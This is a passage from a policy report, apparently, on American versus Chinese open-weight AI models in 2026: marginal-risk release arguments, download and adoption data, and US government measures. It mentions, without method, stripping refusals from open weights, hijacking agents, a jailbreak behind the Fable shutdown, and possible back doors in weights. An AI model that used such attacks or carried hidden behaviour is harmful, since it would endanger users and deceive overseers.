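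Developers in both countries have tried something similar, with modest results. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much of several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were no lower than its general ability would predict. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but still beat its predecessor. An attacker might be able to raise the model's score by teaching it some of the missing material.

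What a model can do once its refusals are removed matters most for public safety, and the evidence doesn't show that Chinese open models are worse than American ones in that respect. For customers who run a model unmodified, DeepSeek's 2025 models were clearly less safe than the American models CAISI tested. GLM-5.2 was much safer than DeepSeek's models but still less safe than the American closed ones.

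### A marginal-risk example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a marginal-risk argument like OpenAI's can depend on which release comes first.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a serious cyberattack, and 2% of them succeed with existing tools. New American and Chinese open models are equally capable, and either would raise the success rate to 5% for anyone who used it after removing its refusals. Of the 100 attackers, 80 would use a model from either country, 10 would use only an American one and 10 only a Chinese one.

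The marginal risk of a release is the number of attackers who gain a better tool, multiplied by the rise in their success rate. If the American model comes first, 90 attackers gain 3 percentage points each, which adds 2.7 successful attacks a year. If the Chinese model is already public, only the 10 attackers who wouldn't use the Chinese model gain anything, and the American release adds 0.3 successful attacks a year.

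| Open models available | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | – |
| American only | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Chinese only | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The same American model is nine times as harmful in one order as in the other, although nothing about it has changed.

An expected Chinese equivalent is a much weaker excuse for releasing an American model than one that is already public. Suppose the Chinese model will appear in six months whatever the American company does. Releasing the American model now adds 2.7 attacks a year for the first six months and 0.3 a year for the next six, or 1.5 over the whole year. That is less than the 2.7 it would add if no Chinese model were coming, but five times the 0.3 it would add if one were already public.

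### Where the argument fails

Developers in each country can cite the other's models to justify releasing their own. OpenAI pointed to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba when it released gpt-oss. A Chinese developer could then point to gpt-oss when it published something slightly better, and the next American company could point to that model. Transformer raises the same worry about safety testing. If DeepSeek skips its safety tests, American companies gain an argument for being less careful too.

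In the invented example, suppose five more releases, alternating between the two countries, each raise the success rate of all 100 attackers by half a percentage point. Each adds only 0.5 attacks a year, which its developer can accurately call small. Together they add 2.5, almost as many as the first release did. Wallace and colleagues therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed limit on absolute risk would do little good unless it applied to both Chinese and American releases.

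The result also depends on what a developer counts as already available. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot could publish anything up to their level and still meet that aim. But attackers can't download those models or strip out their safeguards, so an open model of equal ability would still give them a capability they didn't have. Under this reading, open models could advance by roughly the four to seven months in the British estimate before reaching Moonshot's limit.

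Marginal risk is also a poor measure of harm to users. An American model that is easy to hijack exposes the data of every company that builds an agent on it, even if a Chinese model is just as easy to hijack.

The excuse is also available only to a developer that is behind. If an American company built the world's best open model, it could no longer say that a Chinese developer had already released an equal one, and it would have to show that its model was safe enough to release before any equivalent was available.

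## Whether American releases win users from Chinese models

Publishing American weights spreads American influence only if people use them, and it reduces Chinese influence only if some of those people would otherwise have used a Chinese model. Few companies say which open models they run, so researchers look at how often people download each model, which models they fine-tune, and which they use through services that sell access to many models.

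### What the ATOM Report counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It assigns each model to the region where its developer is headquartered. Lambert founded the ATOM Project, the campaign for American open models, so he has a reason to stress how far behind America is. But he and Brand publish their list of models and describe their methods.

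| Developer's headquarters | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

By this count, China passed the United States in late July 2025, a few days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. American models kept gaining users after that. They added 546 million downloads over the year in the table, but Chinese models added about 1.05 billion.

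Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82%. All the other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than a third of the American total, so the Chinese lead in downloads depends on Alibaba. Alibaba has just kept the weights of its newest flagship closed.

Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, which are fine-tuned versions and other adaptations that people upload. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, nearly all of them built on Qwen. Meta's Llama's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. This measure matters more to people like Ramaswamy and Perault, who care most about which models others build on.

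The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in users' votes on Arena in December 2024, about seven months before China led in downloads. The gap in quality is smaller than the gap in use. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who can choose freely tend to pick the best model.

The researchers changed their method in August 2025. Before then, they used figures from Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes. From August, they used their own daily records and left the spikes in. China's lead grew from 23 million to 428 million after the change, so part of that growth may be noise that the earlier method would have removed.

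### What downloads miss

In these figures, a download is any request for a model's files. Software teams run automated tests that may fetch the same small model repeatedly, and each fetch counts. This probably inflates the total for Qwen, which has many small models. Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads. But a bank that downloads a model once and runs it privately for years counts once, and a cloud host with thousands of customers may also count once. The figures also leave out other sites, such as ModelScope, which is popular in China, so they understate Chinese use.

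The Chinese share also depends on which models researchers count. It is about 56% of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% over the previous year. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites Stanford researchers' figures of 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States in the year to August 2025. Much of the difference comes from models that nobody can assign to a country. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads over four years to individuals or scattered groups, many of whom compress or adapt other developers' models.

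Download figures from the companies themselves need more care. In August 2026 Alibaba said people had downloaded Qwen more than three billion times in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. That would average more than 500 million a month, but Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million in February, when Alibaba had just released a new series. Either downloads more than tripled or Alibaba counted more broadly. The article compares the three billion with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those two figures come from Hugging Face, so the comparison may mix two counting methods.

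Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice the number on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 82,506 of Google's models and about 58,000 of Meta's. By late November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Qwen leads by any of these counts, but Google and Meta together still have a large base of developers.

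### What routing services miss

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account, so its records show which models people run. Lambert and Brand found that, among its ten most-used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

That share counts open models only. Chinese models had 6 to 13% of all OpenRouter use in February, according to CNBC figures cited in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article reports that in the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens and American models, open and closed, processed 19 trillion. But OpenRouter's total that week was 172 trillion, so the two national figures leave out about 66 trillion tokens. The five leading Chinese models account for 81.8 trillion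 of the Chinese figure, which suggests that the national figures cover only the most popular models.

OpenRouter's customers probably care more than most about price, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. The data also leaves out companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that developers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

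Shares on the service change quickly. Llama's fell from 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. A model that Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released in December 2025 had 27.2% by January. People who rent models this way can leave a Chinese supplier as fast as they left Meta. That gives a new American release a chance to win users, but it also weakens the argument that popular models give a country lasting influence.

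### What gpt-oss achieved

Small models get far more downloads than large ones, so Lambert and Brand devised a measure that compares each model with others of its size and age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads so far ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score above 1 means a model is doing better than the tenth-ranked one. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days, though a high score is easier to get in its size class because few developers publish models with between 100 and 250 billion weights. By 23 May 2026, people had downloaded gpt-oss-20b 68.3 million times and gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times. No other model with more than ten billion weights in Lambert and Brand's rankings had as many downloads as either of them. DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million, although it was released more than six months earlier.

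An American release can therefore win many users. It is less clear that gpt-oss won them from Chinese models, since developers can download both. China's overall lead also kept growing after the release, because two popular models could not offset the whole Qwen family.

OpenAI's gpt-oss also did not become a common base for other people's work. Apart from Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma had the largest shares of new derivatives, at about 10% each, and OpenAI's share was well below that. Many people evidently run gpt-oss without modifying it, which helps OpenAI's reputation but gives it less of the influence that Ramaswamy and Perault have in mind.

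### The American supply in 2026

In the first half of 2026, American developers mostly published smaller models. Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* cites a Hugging Face comparison of each country's largest open release each month. The largest American release had fewer than 130 billion weights in five of the seven months to July, while the largest Chinese release always had at least 754 billion.

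The American startup Arcee trained Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion weights, in 33 days for about $20 million. The $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia committed to Ai2 would pay for seven such projects.

In April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, although its Llama models had once led the field. It returned to open weights in August with the small Muse Glimmer models, and on 15 October it released a much larger one, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

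By releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta kept its promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2, though the published version differs slightly from the one its own customers use. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), SiliconANGLE reported that the open model is version 1.2 with extra safety training for use outside Meta's services. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

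Nvidia has published more steadily. Its Nemotron models gained 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, and Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 on Lambert and Brand's relative measure after 60 days. In August Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which fits on a single chip. Thinking Machines, an American startup, published the Inkling family of models. The newest, Inkling 2 Mini, passes text through some of its layers three times, so it works like a model with more than its 26 billion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). Reflection, another startup, announced its first model, Beam, in October.

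| Model | Country | Released | Total weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | February 2026 | 397 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Agreement needed for hosts with over $20 million in revenue |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | United States | August 2026 | 30 billion | OpenMDW, which permits unrestricted commercial use |
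| Muse Spark Open | United States | October 2026 | 816 billion | Agreement needed for hosts with over $20 million in revenue |
| Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Free, with an acceptable-use policy |

Muse Spark Open is still behind the best Chinese models. In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better than K3 at choosing and using tools. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's and Reflection's models had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, he wrote, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He described the American models as "behind but relevant" and noted that they were competing with Chinese models already several months old.

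So far these releases have attracted more attention than use. Inkling 2 Mini received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, the fastest rise for any Western model. But by the end of November, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million, each after more than three months. Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size, had reached 2.1 million in two weeks. The Qwen total combines several versions of the model and the American totals may not, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

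### Why developers choose Chinese models

Price is the usual explanation for why users choose Chinese models. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 $13.41. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many send only their hardest tasks to expensive models and give simple ones to cheap models, including Chinese ones.

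Price helps explain why people choose open models over closed ones, but it explains less well why they choose Chinese open models over American ones, because competition between hosts keeps gpt-oss and Nemotron cheap too. A Chinese model is the better bargain only if it does more with the same amount of computing. Some customers will also pay more for a model they like. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. It was still the most used developer on OpenRouter in October.

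Capability matters most where people rent large models, because they can move to a better one without buying hardware. Llama disappeared from OpenRouter's leading open models within months of Llama 4's release. Capability explains downloads less well. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai publish some of the strongest open models, yet Lambert and Brand found that the three companies have only a fraction of the leaders' downloads. Most people cannot run such models. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses at least 64 chips.

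Qwen's main advantage in downloads is its range of sizes. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, including many that run on a laptop or a phone. In February 2026 people downloaded six small Qwen3 models 32.9 million times, slightly more than the combined total for OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. A startup can test an idea on a small Qwen model and move to a larger one without changing much of its software. DeepSeek has instead focused on large models, and has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights.

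Licences probably helped the Chinese models as well. Qwen's and DeepSeek's licences let companies use and sell the models freely, while Meta attached conditions to Llama. But Llama led the field for a time anyway, and by late 2026 Chinese and American licences no longer differed consistently. Moonshot's terms for hosts now resemble Meta's, and several American developers use permissive licences.

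Frequent releases also keep users. Hugging Face found that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer who publishes often can hold users' attention. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published more consistently than Meta. One exception to this pattern is gpt-oss, whose score on Lambert and Brand's measure was slightly higher after six months than after a week. Apparently, a model that is convenient enough to run can keep its users longer.

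An American developer could copy most of these advantages. It would need to offer a family of models from very small to very large, with a simple licence and regular updates. Nvidia is closest to doing so. A single very large model such as Muse Spark Open or Ergo may win customers on rental services, but it is unlikely to displace Qwen from laptops and test systems.

### Whether users care about nationality

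A researcher could test the effect of nationality directly by offering developers two identical models labeled with different countries of origin. None of these adoption studies did that, so their evidence about nationality is indirect.

In a survey of 1,411 developers, Mozilla asked what made open models difficult to use, but didn't list country of origin as an answer. Developers who avoided Chinese models might have chosen "security, privacy, or compliance concerns" instead. In North America 27% chose that answer, compared with 26% worldwide and 39% in South Asia. If many American developers distrust Chinese models, their distrust didn't raise the North American figure much above the worldwide one. But the question was about open models in general, so it could easily have missed that distrust.

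Hugging Face reported that models tend to be used most in the region that produced them. It attributed this to developers wanting models suited to their own language and technical needs, which is different from loyalty to a country. It also wrote that Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models for commercial use, but gave no figures.

South Korean developers now build on Chinese models more often than on American ones, even though South Korea is an American ally with its own national programme for AI models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023, while American models were the base for 35.9% and South Korean ones for 14.9%.

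Japan's government has even helped pay for models built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from a national AI programme. People discovered from its configuration files that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. If Rakuten kept quiet, it may have feared that some customers would object to the model's origin. Even so, it preferred DeepSeek's model to any American one.

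The best sign of a preference for American models is the popularity of gpt-oss-120b. It had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while Qwen3-235B, the most popular Chinese model in the same size class, had 4.4 million. Some Western companies may have been waiting for a good model that wasn't Chinese. But gpt-oss-120b may also be popular because it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which Qwen3-235B does not, and because it comes from the company that made ChatGPT.

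Downloads of European models grew more slowly than those of American or Chinese models, and the European share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% two years later. This is partial evidence that companies were not simply avoiding Chinese models, since that would have brought users to the French developer Mistral too. Mistral may have lost users because its models were weaker, but being non-Chinese was evidently not enough to keep them.

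## Whom American policy burdened in 2026

Government action is a more direct test than download counts of whether Americans care where a model comes from, because officials have to decide which models a rule covers. But many of the policies discussed in Washington in 2026 never took effect, and a proposal burdens a developer far less than a rule does. The most drastic action of the year cut users off from two closed models, both from the same American company, for up to eighteen days.

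### The June order and the shutdown of Fable

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models to the government before release. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the administration had sped up its work on AI security after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Companies that take part must show officials an unreleased product and may have to wait for their answer.

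Ten days later the Commerce Department used compulsion instead, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

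The department had cited a security concern without saying what it was. The senators write that later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak. By that standard, an equally capable open model would be more worrying, since anyone can remove its refusals altogether. But no open model was as capable as Fable in June, so officials may have acted where the risk was greatest.

The senators thought such interventions would drive customers to Chinese open models, which no American official can suspend. They pointed out that the stock price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, roughly doubled after the shutdown. A single stock price is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because a hospital that builds on a closed American model has to consider that the government might withdraw it without notice.

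### Two accounts of the August exemption

On 4 August, White House officials described the framework for the voluntary reviews in a closed meeting with AI companies. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who took part in the discussions or heard about them. These people agree that open-weight models are exempt, but press accounts differ on whose models the exemption covers.

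*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers open-weight models "made by US companies". Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times, says officials told the leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested either. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), who spoke to three people familiar with the policy, mention no limit by nationality in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

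If the exemption covers only American open models, officials chose to favour them, and Chinese open models remain among those the government would like to test. If it covers every open model, officials exempted models for being open, whatever their nationality. That would be hard to reconcile with a stigma against publishing weights, since models with published weights would be treated more leniently.

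Both accounts could be accurate. The framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Officials would then have needed an explicit exemption only for American open models, because the framework could not cover Chinese ones anyway. Under either account, the burden of the reviews falls on American developers of closed models.

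Chinese models avoid a review before release, but CAISI can still download their published weights and test them without the developer's consent, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

Open weights can't be recalled after release, so the time before release matters most. An official who worried mainly about misuse would probably test open models first. Axios reports that the framework says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". That wording alone would allow a review before release, but Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources said the vetting policy would not apply to open models at all.

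The exemption could still be based on an estimate of risk. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American ones, and officials may have wanted to focus on the most capable models. If so, the exemption would presumably end once an open model reached a certain level of ability, but none of the accounts mentions such a limit.

Officials also had economic reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the day after the meeting that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

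Amodei had asked for tests that were mandatory and that covered both open and closed models, and the framework met neither demand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has separately proposed an independent regulator, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say in safety reviews. It is unclear whether this regulator would have any authority over open models.

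### Restrictions on Chinese developers

Officials considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models directly. On 18 November, Reuters reported that they had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies (republished by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*). Some narrower measures took effect, mostly on chips.

| Measure | What it restricts or would restrict | Status in early December 2026 |
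|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Use of DeepSeek's technology by federal civilian agencies | In force |
| Commerce rule of 16 November | Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres | Issued as an interim rule |
| Entity List: Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary | American exports to Apex | Listed on 23 November |
| Entity List: DeepSeek | American exports to DeepSeek | Approved by a committee in 2025, then held back |
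| Executive order on hosting | American companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
| Security advisory | Nothing, but it would discourage use | Considered |
| Disclosure rule | Companies would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese AI | Under discussion in November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
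| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Defense Department use of models linked to ten Chinese companies | Proposed |

At least one Chinese AI laboratory was already on the Entity List, as the senators' letter notes, and DeepSeek was nearly added. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters article from June, reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and using shell companies to get American chips. The Commerce Department held back the listings because the administration didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing. By June, the department had added no one to the list since the previous October, the longest pause in more than a decade.

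The accusation against DeepSeek was about military work and chips, and the delay was about trade. Both had little to do with its weights. DeepSeek avoided a penalty for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models, so the lack of a listing isn't evidence that officials trusted it.

A listing might also affect an open model less than it seems. Axios says a listing effectively cuts off American access without a licence, while Reuters says it restricts what American companies can send to the listed company. By Reuters's account, a listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy chips or software, but would not by itself stop a startup from running weights it had already downloaded. The senators' example also suggests a limited effect, since investors evidently thought a listed laboratory could still win customers.

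*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no company had been put on the list over distillation by mid-October, although officials had threatened sanctions in July. Anthropic had meanwhile acted on its own, banning tens of thousands of accounts and making changes to its service that it said cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning others could extract. David Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

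The November listing did involve a company that develops open models. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, together with companies tied to Megaspeed, a data centre operator. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* attributes the Megaspeed listings to concern that advanced chips were reaching China. Alibaba called the decision mistaken and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing came a week after Alibaba released Qwen4-Max with closed weights, so closing the weights did not protect the company. But because the dispute was over chips, it doesn't show how officials regard Alibaba's models.

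The rule of 16 November probably burdens Chinese developers more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Chinese companies had been renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad, and that the rule addresses this loophole. It affects what a company can train, whether or not the company publishes the model. Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass.

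Chip policy has also been inconsistent. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped. In June the Pentagon accused Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military.

### Measures aimed at users

Among the measures officials considered, the hosting order comes closest to targeting Chinese openness in particular. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. This would have burdened an open Chinese model offered by Amazon or Microsoft, but not a closed one that a Chinese company ran on its own servers. Yet hosting in America keeps customers' data out of China, so concern about data is a reason to encourage it. Liability makes more sense as a response to concern about hidden behaviour in the weights.

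The disclosure rule would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service. Reuters describes it as part of a "name and shame" campaign, meant to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Stigma researchers call this labelling. Airbnb would have to publish the same notice however its model performed on security tests, while a company using a French model with known flaws would publish nothing. The rule may never be adopted, since it was unclear in November whether it had much support within the administration.

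Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, so the government would have had something to disclose too.

Two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to keep Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work, and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their November report, described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, proposes extending the existing exclusion of DeepSeek to other Chinese developers. A ban in sensitive systems fits the risk fairly well, because a hidden flaw there could do serious damage, but a ban on all federal use would also cover low-risk uses such as a website's search box.

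The defence proposal would go furthest in restricting models based on their ancestry. According to Zhou, section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and seven other Chinese companies. It would also bar "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from these models by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The ban would seem to cover R1 1776, even though Perplexity, an American company, retrained it to remove DeepSeek's censorship.

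Such a rule would guard against back doors that might survive retraining. But unless it exempted models that pass independent tests, no evidence could clear a derivative. In practice, the rule would also burden open models more than closed ones, because outsiders can distil a closed model but can fine-tune, compress or merge a model only if they have its weights.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

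Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, on 27 August 2026. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), the bill's official purpose is to have the Commerce Department encourage people to use American open models. Unlike the request for an open ecosystem in the July letter, the bill is limited to American models.

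The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of "qualified" open models, work with American companies and startups, and develop policies to help these models compete at home and abroad. A qualified model is one that US persons developed and made available. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the definition excludes models from covered nations (countries that US law lists as adversaries) and from entities those nations control. A company based in China would not normally be a US person, so the exclusion probably matters most for American subsidiaries of Chinese groups.

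The department would also have to assess "foreign adversary" models and publish what it found. It would examine:

- risks to Americans' personal and proprietary information
- the security of supply chains
- accuracy and censorship
- safeguards against misuse
- threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or other national security capabilities

The published reports would compare these models with qualified American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. Evans's office says the promotion is only for open models but doesn't limit the risk assessments that way, so they could cover the closed Qwen4-Max as well as the open Kimi K3. If so, the warning would depend on who made the model, and openness would matter only for the promotion.

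The hardest cases are American models built on Chinese ones. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 also started from Chinese weights. In each case a US person developed the final model, though much of what is in it came from a Chinese company. Evans's office doesn't explain how the department should treat such models. The defence proposal would exclude them, but under a generous reading of Evans's definition the department would promote them.

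The bill moved quickly at first. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it for 1 September, alongside bills on memory chips, ticket bots and nitrous oxide. The subcommittee passed it that day, five days after its introduction, and sent it to the full committee. Evans's office announced the result but gave no vote count.

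The bill has had no reported vote since. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of eleven AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. For now, the bill is evidence of what some legislators want, but it has not burdened any developer.

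### The charge of a double standard

Global Times said the bill showed "blatant double standards" because it would promote American open models while requiring regular public announcements about the risks of foreign adversaries' models. It argued that the United States was trying to build an exclusive open-source bloc, and that sharing and free access are the essence of open source.

Evans argues that the two halves serve one purpose. He says China is working to outcompete the United States, steal American innovation and spread its own technological influence, so the United States should make it easier for its startups to compete and also "identify and counter" threats from adversaries. His office adds that the public reports would increase transparency.

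Whether this is a double standard depends on the risk. Beijing can order Chinese developers, but not American ones, to censor their models' answers, so there is a reason for a special report on censorship in Chinese models. The case for singling out Chinese models is much weaker for misuse, since anyone can strip the safeguards from either country's open weights. Yet the department would publish assessments of misuse risks for Chinese models while promoting American ones, and Evans's office mentions no matching report on American models.

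The public assessments could still help a Chinese developer, because a published result as good as GLM-5.2's in CAISI's hijacking tests would reassure customers. Good results could never make GLM-5.2 a qualified model, though, because the definition depends on who developed it. Many governments favour domestic products in this way without implying that foreign ones are disreputable, but the bill also singles out some foreign models for warnings.

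Global Times also wrote that China firmly opposes technology blockades. Six weeks later, China's government proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's most powerful models. This inconsistency weakens the newspaper's claim that China's approach to open source is free of national interest, but it doesn't refute the complaint about the American bill.

### Mistral and the meaning of "foreign"

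The case of Mistral, a French company, can show whether American policy treats Chinese models differently from other foreign models. Mistral was among the first signatories of the July letter, which appears on Nvidia's website and argues that open weights can drive "American sovereignty and prosperity". The signature is weak evidence about American attitudes, however, because Mistral chose to sign and would benefit if Washington did not restrict open models.

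Evans's bill, as Evans's office describes it, would not require the Commerce Department to promote Mistral's models, because Mistral is not a US person, or to publish warnings about them, because France is not a covered nation. An American subsidiary of Mistral might be able to develop a qualifying model, depending on how the bill defines a US person.

Being left out of the department's reports still puts Mistral at a disadvantage. The reports compare Chinese models with American ones, so a business that read them might never learn that a French model was cheaper or better. But any company whose competitor gets government help has the same disadvantage. Chinese developers would face both that disadvantage and the warnings.

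The other proposals treat Mistral much the same way. The ten companies in the defence proposal are all Chinese, and the China FIREWALL Act applies to "foreign entities of concern". These measures are narrower than Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 warning that "relying on foreign AI" was dangerous. Evans's bill does extend slightly beyond Chinese models, since it would apply the same warnings to a Russian open model.

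When American policy has burdened foreigners in general, it has burdened them as users or buyers. The June order cut off Fable's French customers as well as its Chinese ones. According to Tom's Hardware, exporters have also needed licences since 19 November to ship the best AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies operating there.

### The five cases compared

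The table completes the comparison of the five cases with what the government had done or proposed by early December 2026.

| Case | Costs in force | Costs considered or proposed | Treatment in Evans's bill | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
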